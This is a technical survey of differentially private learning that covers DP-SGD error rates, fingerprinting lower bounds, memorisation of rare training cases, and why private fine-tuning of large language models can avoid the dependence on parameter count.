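Theorists can leave out clipping when they assume a 1-Lipschitz loss, because its gradients have length at most 1. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues set σ = √(8T log(1/δ))/(εn) in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (2019) to make T steps private together. The noise grows as √T because the total privacy loss over T steps grows at about that rate. The batch size m does not appear in the formula because two effects cancel: a larger batch is more likely to contain a given example, but it gives that example's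 gradient less weight in the average.

The formula doesn't contain p either, but the length of the noise vector depends on p. Its squared length is a sum of p squares, each averaging σ², so its length is about σ√p. If σ = 0.01, the noise has length 0.1 for a model with 100 parameters and length 100 for a model with 10^8. The clipped gradient has length at most 1 in both cases. The algorithm must add noise in every direction, because an example's gradient might point anywhere in the p-dimensional space.

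In any one direction the noise is still small, and most of it is at right angles to the gradient. It does harm by gradually carrying the parameters away from the best setting. With step size η, one update reduces the squared distance to the best parameters by at least 2η times the current excess risk, on average, but it also adds up to η²(1 + pσ²). The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below zero, so the excess risk averaged over all the steps is at most

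1/(2ηT) + η(1 + pσ²)/2.

With the best choice of η, this equals √((1 + pσ²)/T). Substituting the formula for σ gives

√(1/T + 8p log(1/δ)/(ε²n²)).

Taking more steps shrinks the first term but not the second, because each extra step means adding more noise to all of them. This leaves an excess empirical risk, meaning the excess risk on the training examples, of order √(p log(1/δ))/(εn).

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) proved this rate up to logarithmic factors, along with a lower bound of order √p/(εn). Its version of the algorithm uses one random example per step and takes n² steps.

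### From the training data to new examples

A hospital cares about the excess risk on new patients, called the excess population risk. The 2014 paper's bound on this risk was weaker, of order p^(1/4)/√n when ε is constant and n is at least about √p. When p and n are both 10^8, that is 0.01, whereas the known lower bounds allowed an excess risk as small as 0.0001.

Bassily and colleagues closed this gap in 2019 by measuring how much the trained model depends on each example. If the loss is smooth enough, replacing one training example changes the model's expected loss on any other example by at most ηT/n. A model that depends so little on single examples does almost as well on new data as on its training data. More steps therefore lower the loss on the training data, but they widen the gap to new data and require more noise. The 2019 algorithm stops after at most n/8 steps, or earlier if the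 noise would otherwise become longer than half the longest possible gradient. Its excess population risk is of order

√(p log(1/δ))/(εn) + 1/√n.

The second term is the error that even a non-private learner cannot avoid. Both terms are optimal in the worst case, and Bassily and colleagues extended the result to non-smooth losses. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the dependence on p can disappear if the gradients lie mostly in a few directions.

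### How many examples the rates require

To bring both terms down to α, a private learner needs about max(√(p log(1/δ))/(αε), 1/α²) examples. A non-private learner needs only about 1/α².

A small language model has about p = 10^8 parameters. With all constants set to one, ε = 1, δ = 10^(−5) and α = 0.1, private training of a model this size needs about 339,000 examples, while non-private training needs 100. Experiments often use δ = 10^(−5), but that is too large for a dataset of this size because it would allow an algorithm to publish about three complete records. Reducing δ to 10^(−8) raises the private requirement to about 429,000 examples, so the choice of δ matters far less than the number of parameters.

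Pure differential privacy needs much more data. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta showed that the lowest possible excess empirical risk under pure privacy is of order p/(εn), and they achieved it with the exponential mechanism. In the same case as before, this requires about a billion examples.

The data ratio under approximate privacy is α√(p log(1/δ))/ε or 1, whichever is larger. The ratio falls as the hospital asks for more accuracy, because the private requirement grows as 1/α and the non-private requirement as 1/α². The table shows the ratio for ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−5), again with constants set to one.

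| Parameters | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^4 | 34 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 10^6 | 339 | 34 | 3.4 |
| 10^8 | 3,393 | 339 | 34 |

Once n exceeds p log(1/δ)/ε², the privacy term falls below the statistical term, and privacy changes the excess population risk by at most a constant factor. For the model with 10^8 parameters, this takes about 1.2 billion examples, or 2.8 billion with a more suitable δ of 10^(−12). By then the excess risk is only about 0.00003 or less, far lower than most applications need. The excess empirical risk has no such threshold, because a non-private learner can fit the training data as well as the model allows, so the noise only adds error at every n.

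The constants are not one in the guarantee that Bassily and colleagues prove for smooth losses, which has a factor of 10 and requires δ to be at most 1/n². For the same p, ε and α, this guarantee needs about 5.6 million examples. The algorithm then makes only 312 steps, but each uses a batch of almost 158,000 examples, so it goes through the data about nine times.

Large models also make private training slower. *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles* (Menart and Nikolov, 2025) proves that, for smooth losses, every private algorithm must compute at least √p/α gradients of single examples, up to logarithmic factors. With 10^8 parameters and α = 0.1, that is about 100,000 gradients, whereas about 100 are enough without privacy.

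For losses that are not smooth, the lower bound for DP-SGD also depends on the batch size. With constants set to one, training requires about 100 million gradients in total with batches of 100 examples, but about two million with batches of 10,000. In non-private training, by contrast, large batches tend to waste gradients when p is large.

### When non-private learning also depends on p

The ratio of private to non-private data needed grows with p only because the non-private requirement stays fixed. Whether it stays fixed depends on the scale of the data, as estimating an average shows. If every record is a vector of length at most 1, the squared error of the average of n records is at most 1/n, however many coordinates the vectors have. According to *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023), the worst-case squared error with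 privacy is at least of order p/(ε²n²) + 1/n. The number of records needed for a fixed accuracy therefore grows as √p with privacy and does not grow with p without it.

Suppose instead that each coordinate has a variance of 1, so every additional coordinate adds sampling error. The squared error is then p/n without privacy, and privacy adds about p² log(1/δ)/(ε²n²), as Brown (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Score Attack and Fingerprinting*. To estimate the whole vector to within a distance α, a non-private learner needs p/α² records, and a private one needs about p√(log(1/δ))/(αε) if that is larger. Both numbers are proportional to p, so their ratio does not depend on p.

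Linear regression behaves similarly. Rubinstein, Ge and Hopkins (2026), in *Private Linear Regression via a Down-Sensitivity to Privacy Reduction*, give an efficient private algorithm that needs about

p/α² + p log(1/δ)/(αε) + p log(1/δ)/ε

examples, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose a hospital predicts blood pressure from 100 measurements, with α = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6). The first term is 10,000 and the other two add about 15,000, so the total is about 2.5 times the first term, and this factor would be the same for any other number of measurements.

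DP-SGD can need many more examples on this problem, at least about p√κ/ε, where κ is the condition number, a measure of how unevenly the data spread out in different directions. If κ is a million, the same hospital would need at least about 100,000 examples.

### Fingerprinting

The analysis of DP-SGD does not rule out a better private algorithm that avoids the factor of √p. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) proved that no private algorithm can avoid this factor for the simple task of estimating p averages. The proof uses fingerprinting codes, an idea from copyright protection.

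A film distributor can hide a different string of bits in each buyer's copy to trace leaks. Several buyers might combine their copies to disguise the source, but wherever their strings all have the same bit, the combined copy must have it too. Boneh and Shaw designed strings, called fingerprinting codes, that still let the distributor identify at least one of these buyers. Tardos later found codes for n buyers that are only about n² bits long.

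Bun, Ullman and Vadhan use the n strings as the records of a dataset. Suppose an algorithm publishes the share of records with a 1 in each of the p positions, to within 1/3. Where all the records have the same value, the published share is within 1/3 of that value and rounds to it. The rounded answers therefore have the same property as the combined film, and the distributor's method can identify one of the records in the dataset. Differential privacy rules this out, so if the algorithm is private, p must be too small for a code with n buyers, and n must be at least about √p.

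This kind of tracing also works in practice, and Homer and colleagues had already used a closely related attack on public genetic datasets. Fingerprinting is the most widely used method for proving lower bounds under approximate privacy, according to Peter, Tsfadia and Ullman (2024) in *Smooth Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Algorithms via Padding-and-Permuting Fingerprinting Codes*.

Brown gives a short modern version that needs no codes. Each record has p numbers, drawn from normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown means. An algorithm publishes estimates of the p means, with a typical error of α in each. An attacker who knows the true means can score any record by multiplying the estimate's error in each coordinate by the record's deviation from the true mean, then adding up the p products.

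1. For a fresh record that was not in the dataset, the errors and the deviations are independent. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the score is zero on average and its typical size is at most α√p.
2. For the records in the dataset, the scores tend to be positive, because each record pulls the estimates towards itself. If the algorithm publishes the sample averages, the n scores add up to p on average. Brown proves that the total is at least p/2 for every algorithm whose estimates are reasonably close to the sample averages, when the true means are themselves random.
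3. Replacing one record with a fresh one hardly changes the output of a private algorithm. For ε ≤ 1 and a small enough δ, the average score of a record in the dataset can therefore be at most about 2ε·α√p.

Adding up the third bound over n records and comparing it with the second gives p/2 ≤ 2εn·α√p, so

n ≥ √p/(4αε).

For p = 10^8, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, this is 25,000 records. An algorithm that ignores the data and always publishes zeros is perfectly private, but the second step fails for it because its estimates are too far from the sample averages to meet the condition.

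Without privacy, the number of records needed grows only as log p, even if all the estimates have to be accurate at once. For 10^8 yes-or-no questions, 1,106 random respondents are enough, by a standard bound, to estimate the share of people who would answer yes to every question to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. Doubling the number of questions adds about 35 respondents without privacy, but multiplies the number needed by 1.4 with privacy.

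Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, added the missing dependence on δ. They copy each record k times before running the private algorithm, with k of order log(1/δ). The dataset then contains only n/k different records, and group privacy still gives each of them some protection. They then apply a fingerprinting code that accuses an innocent person with probability at most about δ. Such a code can be built with (n/k)² log(1/δ) bits. This gives a lower bound on n of order √(p log(1/δ))/(αε), which matches, up to a constant factor, the best algorithms for estimating averages. The bound requires δ to be well below 1/n.

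Bassily, Smith and Thakurta extended the lower bound from averaging to training. In their example, each record is a vector whose p entries are all 1/√p or −1/√p, and the loss falls as the parameters align more closely with the record. The best parameters therefore point in the same direction as the average of the records. If a private training algorithm achieved low excess risk with too few records, it would reveal that direction accurately, and so would solve the averaging problem with fewer records than the lower bound allows. This loss is linear, about as simple as a convex loss can be, so the factor √p does not come from complexity in the model.

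### What a non-private learner reveals

The lower bounds show that an accurate learner with too little data cannot be private, but not how much it reveals. It might expose only one patient. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can be forced to expose many. The subscript in the title refers to a way of measuring distance, not to the number of parameters.

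A record is traceable if someone who has the record and the trained parameters can tell that it was in the training data, while rarely making the same claim about fresh records. For ordinary Euclidean distance, there is a convex problem on which every learner that beats the best private excess risk by a factor of about log² n makes at least on the order of 1/α² records traceable, where α is the learner's excess risk. Non-private learning also needs about 1/α² examples, so a learner that uses no more data than necessary exposes a constant fraction of its training set. A learner that gives up the formal privacy guarantee to save data is therefore not almost private.

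Learning a threshold is different because thresholds on infinitely many points have no private learner, yet a non-private learner can expose just a handful of patients, such as those whose readings are closest to the cut-off. Voitovych and colleagues show that a class with VC dimension v can be learned from n records while leaving at most about v log² n of them traceable, and for thresholds they remove the log² n factor.

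## How does privacy raise the cost of learning rare cases?

A private learner cannot rely on a fact that appears in only one or two records, because its output must stay nearly the same if those records change. This difficulty depends on how many records support the fact, not on the size of the class or the number of parameters, so adding unrelated records does not reduce it.

### Seven records instead of one

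Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its clinical notes, and a few of the notes mention the three-digit code of a newly opened clinic. Each note is one record, all 1,000 codes are equally likely beforehand, and nothing else in the data gives a hint. Without privacy, one note is enough to learn the code. With ε = 1, group privacy limits what the model can learn from k notes:

1. Blank out the code in all k notes. The model now has no information about it, so its chance of giving the right code is 1 in 1,000, averaged over the possible codes.
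2. Restore the k notes. This changes k records, so it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most e^k.
3. The chance of a right answer is therefore at most e^k/1000.

This limit is 0.27% for one note, 2% for three and 40% for six, so the model needs at least seven notes to be right more than half the time. The exponential mechanism, which scores each code by the number of notes that contain it, reaches this accuracy with 14 notes. Ignoring δ makes little difference here, since δ = 10^(−6) would raise the limit for six notes by only about 0.02 percentage points.

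If one note in 10,000 mentions the code, the hospital needs about 70,000 notes to expect seven mentions and 10,000 to expect one, so the data ratio for this fact is at least about seven. With ε = 0.1, the minimum rises to 63 mentions. With ε = 8, which is common in experiments on language models, the bound no longer rules out learning the code from a single mention. A nine-digit number would still take at least three mentions at ε = 8, and 21 at ε = 1.

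Differential privacy protects harmless facts as strictly as sensitive ones, so a clinic's code that appears in one note gets the same protection as a patient's phone number.

### Why accurate learners memorise rare examples

Forgetting one code barely affects accuracy, but a dataset may contain thousands of cases that appear only once. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) calculates how much accuracy a learner loses by ignoring them. He models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as groups of patients in whom a disease presents differently. All members of a subpopulation have the same label, and the learner does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is.

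A learner memorises an example's label if it predicts that label well when the example is in the training data, but poorly when it is left out. Suppose only one of n patients in a hospital's data has a particular presentation. The presentation may be so rare that the hospital will never see it again, so memorising the label is useless. Or its true frequency may be about 1/n, so the label will help with future patients. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner has to memorise the label in both to be as accurate as possible.

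The loss from not doing so depends on the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. If f is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, this average is

τ₁ = E[f²(1 − f)^(n−1)] / E[f(1 − f)^(n−1)].

Feldman proves that a learner's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ₁ times the expected number of these single examples it mislabels.

One of his examples has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the kth most common subpopulation is 1/k as frequent as the most common one. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulations, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally likely labels, the best possible learner has an error of about 15%. A learner that just guesses for subpopulations with a single training example has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

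A private learner can do slightly better than guessing. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, its chance of labelling a single example correctly is at most e/10, or 27%, so privacy adds at least 5.8 points to the error. The bound no longer limits accuracy once ε reaches ln 10, about 2.3, though a particular private algorithm may still do much worse than the bound requires.

The argument assumes that the other examples do not reveal the label. If a rare presentation resembles a common one with the same diagnosis, the learner can generalise from the common one without memorising the rare one. The argument also assumes that a learner's prediction for one member of a subpopulation carries over, at least partly, to the others. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on image datasets, including ImageNet. Removing the examples whose labels a network had memorised significantly lowered its accuracy,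 and some of those examples affected the predictions for visually similar test images.

### Memorising irrelevant details

Feldman's theorem concerns memorizing labels, but learners may have to memorize much more. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which every near-optimal learner must store a constant fraction of all the information in its training data, most of it useless for the task.

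In one task, each record is a string of p bits. Each subpopulation fixes a few of the bits, and the rest are random. The learner has to identify which subpopulation a new string belongs to. If it has seen only one string from a subpopulation, it cannot tell which bits are fixed, so it has to keep nearly the whole string. Brown and colleagues trained logistic regression models and neural networks on synthetic data of this kind. Using only queries to the models, they recovered over 97% of the bits in examples that were the only ones from their subpopulation.

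Another task simplifies next-word prediction. Each subpopulation has its own hidden string of bits, and the learner sees the start of the string, cut off at a random length, and the bit that follows. The learner may be tested on the bit at any position, so it has to remember everything it has seen of the string.

Differential privacy rules out this much memorisation. With ε = 1 and a small δ, a private learner's output can contain only about two bits of information about the sample per record, beyond what the distribution reveals, and this limit holds however long the records are. But an accurate learner for these tasks needs a number of bits proportional to p.

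Brown and colleagues assume that the subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language or images. They also set the number of subpopulations to match the sample size, so that many appear exactly once. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, concludes that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

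A learner needs to memorise less as it sees more examples from a cluster. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, measured how much a learner must retain about its sample to recognise new members of a cluster after seeing k examples from it. In the task with fixed bits, the amount is about p/4^k, up to logarithmic factors, as long as k is small compared with log p. The random bits rarely agree across several examples, so the learner can identify the fixed bits from a few examples.

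The amount of memorisation required falls more slowly, as p/k, if the examples are noisy copies of a common centre and no single coordinate is reliable. The learner can average the k examples to reduce the noise, and then needs only about p/k coordinates of the average to recognise the cluster. If the coordinates are bits, almost no memorisation is necessary once k exceeds about √p log p, because the learner can reconstruct the centre. Feldman and colleagues also prove that in a mixture of many clusters, those with the fewest examples add the most to the total memorisation.

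### When the average hides the cost

Rare cases do not always matter for average accuracy. Feldman proves that if no subpopulation has a frequency close to 1/n, ignoring examples that appear only once may barely increase the error. For instance, a dataset of 10,000 records may contain thousands of rare cases, each with a true frequency of at most 1 in 200 million. If everything else is common enough to appear many times, ignoring all these rare cases adds at most 0.01 percentage points to a learner's error.

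But a small average loss can be a large loss for a small group. In another of Feldman's examples, two groups each have 5,000 subpopulations and ten possible labels, but one group has 50,000 training examples and the other only 10,000. The lowest achievable errors are about 1.8% and 11.3%. Privacy with ε = 1.8 adds at least 1.5 percentage points to the larger group's error and 3.5 to the smaller group's. The average increase over everyone is 1.8 points, about half the smaller group's increase.

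DP-SGD can affect small groups even when this bound does not apply. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derive bounds on a group's test loss in which the privacy term grows as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its distinguishing features become weaker relative to the noise. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, prove that DP-SGD's error on rare cases can be significantly larger than its overall error, and attribute this to the combination of clipping and noise.

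Recent experiments find unequal effects in some settings but not all:

- **Image classification:** *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a test on coloured digits in which 75% of the examples belonged to the majority groups. An audit that planted a minority example could prove a privacy loss of at least ε = 1.145, compared with 0.043 for a majority example. A defence that removed memorised examples therefore removed more from the minority groups and lowered their accuracy more.
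- **Image generation:** *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) reports that privacy can degrade generated images of under-represented groups disproportionately, but does not always do so.
- **Synthetic tables:** in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), strong privacy put the minority at a disadvantage when the method modelled each group separately, because the same noise hides more of a smaller group's signal. Privacy had no visible effect on a simpler method, probably because that method's other errors were larger.

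*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) examines stereotyping, rather than accuracy, in language models. Private models showed less bias toward stereotyped sentences when scoring given text, but this improvement did not carry over consistently to generated text or question answering.

### New facts and new styles in language models

The same reasoning suggests that private fine-tuning should teach a model a new style or format far more easily than new facts. If all 10,000 of the hospital's notes have the same layout, the model can learn it without depending much on any one note, because changing one leaves 9,999 examples. The new clinic's code may appear in only three notes, so learning it would depend much more on each one.

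In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how well private fine-tuning teaches facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J was trained. The model then wrote an article for each of these titles, and another language model split the results into claims and checked them against the original articles. The table shows the average share of claims that were correct.

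| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the science articles, where many of the concepts could already have appeared in the model's pretraining data, private fine-tuning kept a little over a third of the gain. On the AI articles, where most of the subjects were new, it kept a fifth of the gain at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. The differences are small, and on the AI articles the difference between ε = 16 and no privacy was not statistically significant when each topic counted equally. But human annotators also found a gap. Among the articles that scored at least 50% on the automatic test, they found support in the original for 54% of the claims from the non-private model and 32% of those from the model with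 ε = 16.

When the private models had failed to learn something, they sometimes made up an answer. Asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms, the model with ε = 16 described a first-person shooter game. The non-private model was also wrong, but came closer by describing scientific software. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, which may make such errors more likely. Private training did not noticeably damage what the model already knew from pretraining.

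On the science topics where the private models got more facts wrong than the non-private one, they often had better perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so perplexity did not reveal the problem. The private models may have learned the general style of the articles but not the details, although the experiment did not measure style separately.

To find out how often a fact has to appear for a model to learn it, Ramesh and colleagues also trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared in between 1 and 60 examples, and training made 15 passes over the data. Without privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared in a single example. At ε = 30 it needed 60 examples, and at ε = 13 or below it did not learn even the facts with 60 examples. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch did worse. These thresholds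 are rough because there were only five facts at each frequency.

Group privacy alone cannot explain such high thresholds. At ε = 6.4, the strictest setting in the test, the bound would require only two examples even if all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary had been equally likely answers, but DP-SGD failed with 60. Much of the difficulty in this test therefore comes from the training method, and a better private algorithm might learn rare facts from far fewer examples.

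## Why can private fine-tuning of a large model avoid the parameter penalty?

Private fine-tuning can avoid the factor of √p when the loss is sensitive to changes in only a few directions in parameter space, because noise in the other directions has little effect on the loss. Theorists have proved this for convex losses. Measurements on small language models suggest something similar happens during fine-tuning, but they do not establish that the conditions of the theorems hold.

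### The puzzle

Under the worst-case rate of √p/(εn), a model with four times as many parameters needs twice as many private examples. In 2021 and 2022, however, several research groups found that larger pretrained models did better under privacy. *DPZero* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites one such result for GPT-2. Privacy with ε = 6.8 lowered BLEU, a score for generated text, by 5.1 points for the version with 345 million parameters but by only 4.3 points for the version with 1.5 billion, even though √p is about twice as large for the bigger model.

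Those runs trained only small matrices added to the model, but Li and colleagues note that training many more of the parameters often worked about as well. Larger models also did better in the more recent *DP-SelFT* (2026), where three RoBERTa models of increasing size judged whether one sentence follows from another with 59.8%, 72.0% and 79.7% accuracy at ε = 5. Some of that rise would probably occur without privacy too.

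When a model is trained from scratch, by contrast, privacy can make the best model size much smaller. Ramesh and colleagues cite scaling laws from 2025 in which the best model for a computing budget of 10^22 operations has about 10^8 parameters with privacy and about 10^10 without it.

### Losses that ignore most directions

The first partial answer concerns generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, where the loss on each record depends on the parameters only through a weighted sum of that record's measurements. The gradient for a record is then a multiple of its list of measurements, so every gradient lies in the space that the records span. The dimension of this space, called the rank of the data, is at most n and can be much smaller.

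Suppose a hospital stores 1,000 measurements per patient, but all of them are linear combinations of the same ten underlying quantities, so the data has rank 10. DP-SGD adds noise to all 1,000 weights, but the noise in 990 independent directions doesn't change any patient's weighted sum, so it doesn't affect the loss.

Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, proved that the excess empirical risk for unconstrained generalized linear models is of order √(rank · log(1/δ))/(εn), where rank is the rank of the data. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, p. In the usual analysis of DP-SGD, each step's noise adds a term proportional to p to the squared distance from the best parameters. Song and colleagues count only the part of the distance that lies in the span of the data, so the term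 is proportional to the rank instead. They also proved that no private algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor of about √log(1/δ).

The rank can be as large as n, but even then the excess population risk depends only on n, ε and δ. With constants set to one, ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−5), about 1,150 examples are enough for an excess risk of α = 0.1, however many parameters the model has.

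This does not contradict the worst-case lower bound, which also covers generalised linear models but requires the parameters to stay in a bounded domain. The example used to prove that bound has a linear loss, whose minimum lies on the domain's boundary. Without a boundary, the loss has no minimum, so the example no longer applies.

The argument for the upper bound also fails when the domain is bounded. If the domain is a ball of radius 1 and the noise in the useless directions has length 100, projecting the parameters back into the domain divides all of them, including the useful ones, by about 100. *Lower Bounds for Differentially Private ERM* (Liu and Lu, 2021) identifies this projection as the reason the method fails on a bounded domain.

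For some convex losses, the √p factor remains even without a boundary. Liu and Lu proved a lower bound of order √(p log(1/δ))/(εn) for general convex losses on an unbounded domain, where Song and colleagues had remarked that the earlier lower bound fails. The proof extends a loss beyond its original bounded domain so that moving an outside point back into the domain never increases the loss. Moving a private algorithm's output back also preserves its privacy, because this step uses no data. An algorithm that beat the bound on the unbounded domain would therefore also beat it on the bounded one, which is impossible. So the √p factor disappears only if the loss does not depend on most directions in parameter space.

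### Restricted Lipschitz continuity

The gradients of a language model need not lie exactly in any small space. Li and colleagues therefore asked how much of a gradient remains outside the best small space. A loss F is restricted Lipschitz continuous with coefficients G₀, G₁, …, G_p if, for every k, there is a projection P_k onto a k-dimensional subspace such that

‖(I − P_k)∇F(θ)‖ ≤ G_k for every parameter setting θ.

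G_k is an upper bound on the length of any gradient after removing the part that lies in a fixed k-dimensional subspace. G₀ is the ordinary Lipschitz constant, and G_p is zero. If a model has three parameters and the entries of its gradient never exceed 1, 0.1 and 0.01, then G₀ is about 1.005, G₁ about 0.1005 and G₂ 0.01. A generalised linear model on data of rank 10 has G₁₀ = 0.

Suppose the loss is convex, the domain is unbounded, and training starts within distance D of the best parameters. Li and colleagues prove that, for every k from 1 to p, DP-SGD with suitable settings has an excess empirical risk of at most a constant times

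G₀D√(k log(1/δ))/(εn) + D√(Σ s² 2^s G²_m), with m = 2^(s−1)k,

where s runs from 1 to about log₂(p/k) + 1. The first term is the usual error for a model with only k parameters, and the second accounts for all the other directions. The algorithm never has to find the subspaces. The choice of k affects only the step size and the strength of a small penalty that pulls the parameters towards their starting point.

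A proof that simply splits each gradient into a part inside the k-dimensional subspace and a remainder of length at most G_k does not remove p from the bound. The noise moves the parameters a distance proportional to √p, and the proof multiplies the remainder by that distance, so the bound depends on p even when the remainder is small.

Li and colleagues instead divide the remaining directions into bands, each with up to twice as many dimensions as the one before. The noise moves the parameters a distance proportional to the square root of a band's dimension, so it moves them further in larger bands, but the gradient there is smaller. If G_k falls as k^(−c), doubling the dimension multiplies the distance by √2 and the gradient by 2^(−c). The product of the two shrinks from band to band exactly when c is greater than 1/2, and the sum over all bands then stays below a limit that does not depend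 on p.

In that case, choosing the best k gives an excess empirical risk of order

G₀D · (√log(1/δ)/(εn))^(2c/(1+2c)).

For new examples, the bound also includes the usual statistical error of G₀D/√n. If ε is constant and δ is a fixed power of 1/n, this error dominates for large n, so privacy changes the rate by at most a constant factor.

In the earlier example with p = 10^8 and α = 0.1, again with constants set to one, this reduces the requirement from about 339,000 examples to about 107 if c = 1. The best k in that case is 10, so the noise does about as much harm as it would in a model with ten parameters. If c = 0.6, the requirement is about 231 examples.

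The hidden constants matter more when the decay is slow. For a model of this size, summing over the bands multiplies the second term by about 5 when c = 1 and by more than 30 when c = 0.6.

### Gradients during fine-tuning

To see whether language models behave like this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used over 60,000 examples, with ε = 8 and δ = n^(−1.1). The model answered by filling in a missing word in a template. They trained only the query and value matrices in its attention layers, which have about 7 million parameters. Accuracy was about 90% with privacy and 92% without. They then examined the gradients:

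1. They trained privately for 2,000 steps, although 200 gave similar accuracy, and saved the average clipped gradient at each step before adding noise.
2. They stacked these gradients into a matrix with 2,000 rows and 7 million columns and computed its principal components. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the gradients' total squared length each one captures. The method, orthogonal iteration, repeatedly multiplies a set of trial directions by the matrix and its transpose, then makes them perpendicular again.
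3. They plotted the 1,000 largest singular values, which measure how much gradient lies along each component. The kth value fell roughly as k^(−0.6).
4. They trained again with only the part of each average gradient that lay in the top 10, 20 or 100 components, while still adding noise to all 7 million parameters. With 100 components, the model regained its original accuracy.

This is a diagnostic, not a private training method, because the components come from gradients without added noise. It suggests that 100 directions contain nearly everything the model needed to learn for this task.

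The singular values also fell quickly when Li and colleagues changed the number of saved gradients, left out the first 300 steps, or used two larger RoBERTa models with about 14 million and 50 million trained parameters. The values fell at a similar rate in DistilGPT-2, which they trained to turn structured data into sentences.

The retraining result was less robust. When they replaced the fill-in-the-word format with a new, randomly initialised prediction layer, training in the top 100 components reached about 90% accuracy in some runs but about 50%, no better than guessing, in others. They suspect the random layer caused this.

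### How well the theorem fits

The measured exponent of 0.6 describes how fast the singular values fall, so it can't be compared directly with the condition c > 1/2, which applies to G_k. A singular value measures the gradient along one component, whereas G_k has to cover all the components beyond the first k together. For G_k to fall faster than k^(−1/2), the singular values would have to fall faster than 1/k.

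If all 2,000 singular values followed the fitted k^(−0.6), the components after the first 100 would contain about 20% of the squared length. A typical gradient would then keep about 45% of its length after removing the top 100 components, while a decay of k^(−1/2) from G₀ would leave at most 10%. Some of the remainder is probably sampling noise, because each saved gradient came from a batch and G_k applies to the average over the whole dataset. Even so, the published spectrum does not show that the condition holds.

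The condition may also be stricter than necessary. Li and colleagues tested DP-SGD on an artificial convex problem, a version of finding the central point of 10,000 records. In the two versions with decaying coefficients, G_k fell as about k^(−1/4) and k^(−1/2), too slowly for the theorem that removes p to apply. The loss still levelled off as the number of parameters increased. In a third version, where all the coefficients were equal, the loss kept growing.

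Two other gaps are harder to close. The theorem assumes a convex loss, but the loss of a language model is not convex. G_k is also defined over every parameter setting, while the experiment followed the gradients along single training runs. If a gradient has almost no component in some direction, the loss may be flat in that direction, so that noise does no harm, or the parameters may be at the bottom of a steep valley, where noise would raise the loss. Noise had already moved the parameters during private training, so steep walls would probably have shown up in the measured gradients, but only near the path the model took.

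The decay may not occur for another model or task. Li and colleagues say that their experiments do not completely validate the condition, even near the best parameters.

### Curvature and DPZero

Zhang and colleagues proved a related result without assuming convexity. They assume that a fixed matrix H limits the loss's curvature everywhere, where curvature is how quickly the slope changes in each direction. The effective rank r is the sum of H's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. If the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, r is only about 19 for 10^8 parameters, even though the loss curves in every direction.

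Their algorithm, DPZero, is a zeroth-order method, which means that it uses values of the loss but never computes a gradient. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction without looking at the data.
2. For each example, compute the loss a little way forwards and a little way backwards along that direction, and use the difference to estimate the slope.
3. Clip these slopes, average them over the whole dataset, and add noise to the average.
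4. Move along the random direction by an amount proportional to the noisy average.

The direction contains no private information, so the algorithm has to add noise to only one number instead of p. It can also clip the slopes tightly, because the slope along a random direction is rarely much larger than its typical size. The table compares how the error grows with p and r for DPZero, ordinary private gradient descent, and a naive zeroth-order method that adds noise in every direction.

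| Method | Any smooth loss | Effective rank r |
|---|---|---|
| Naive zeroth-order method | p^1.5 | p√r |
| DPZero | √p · log p | √r · log p |
| Private gradient descent | √p | √r |

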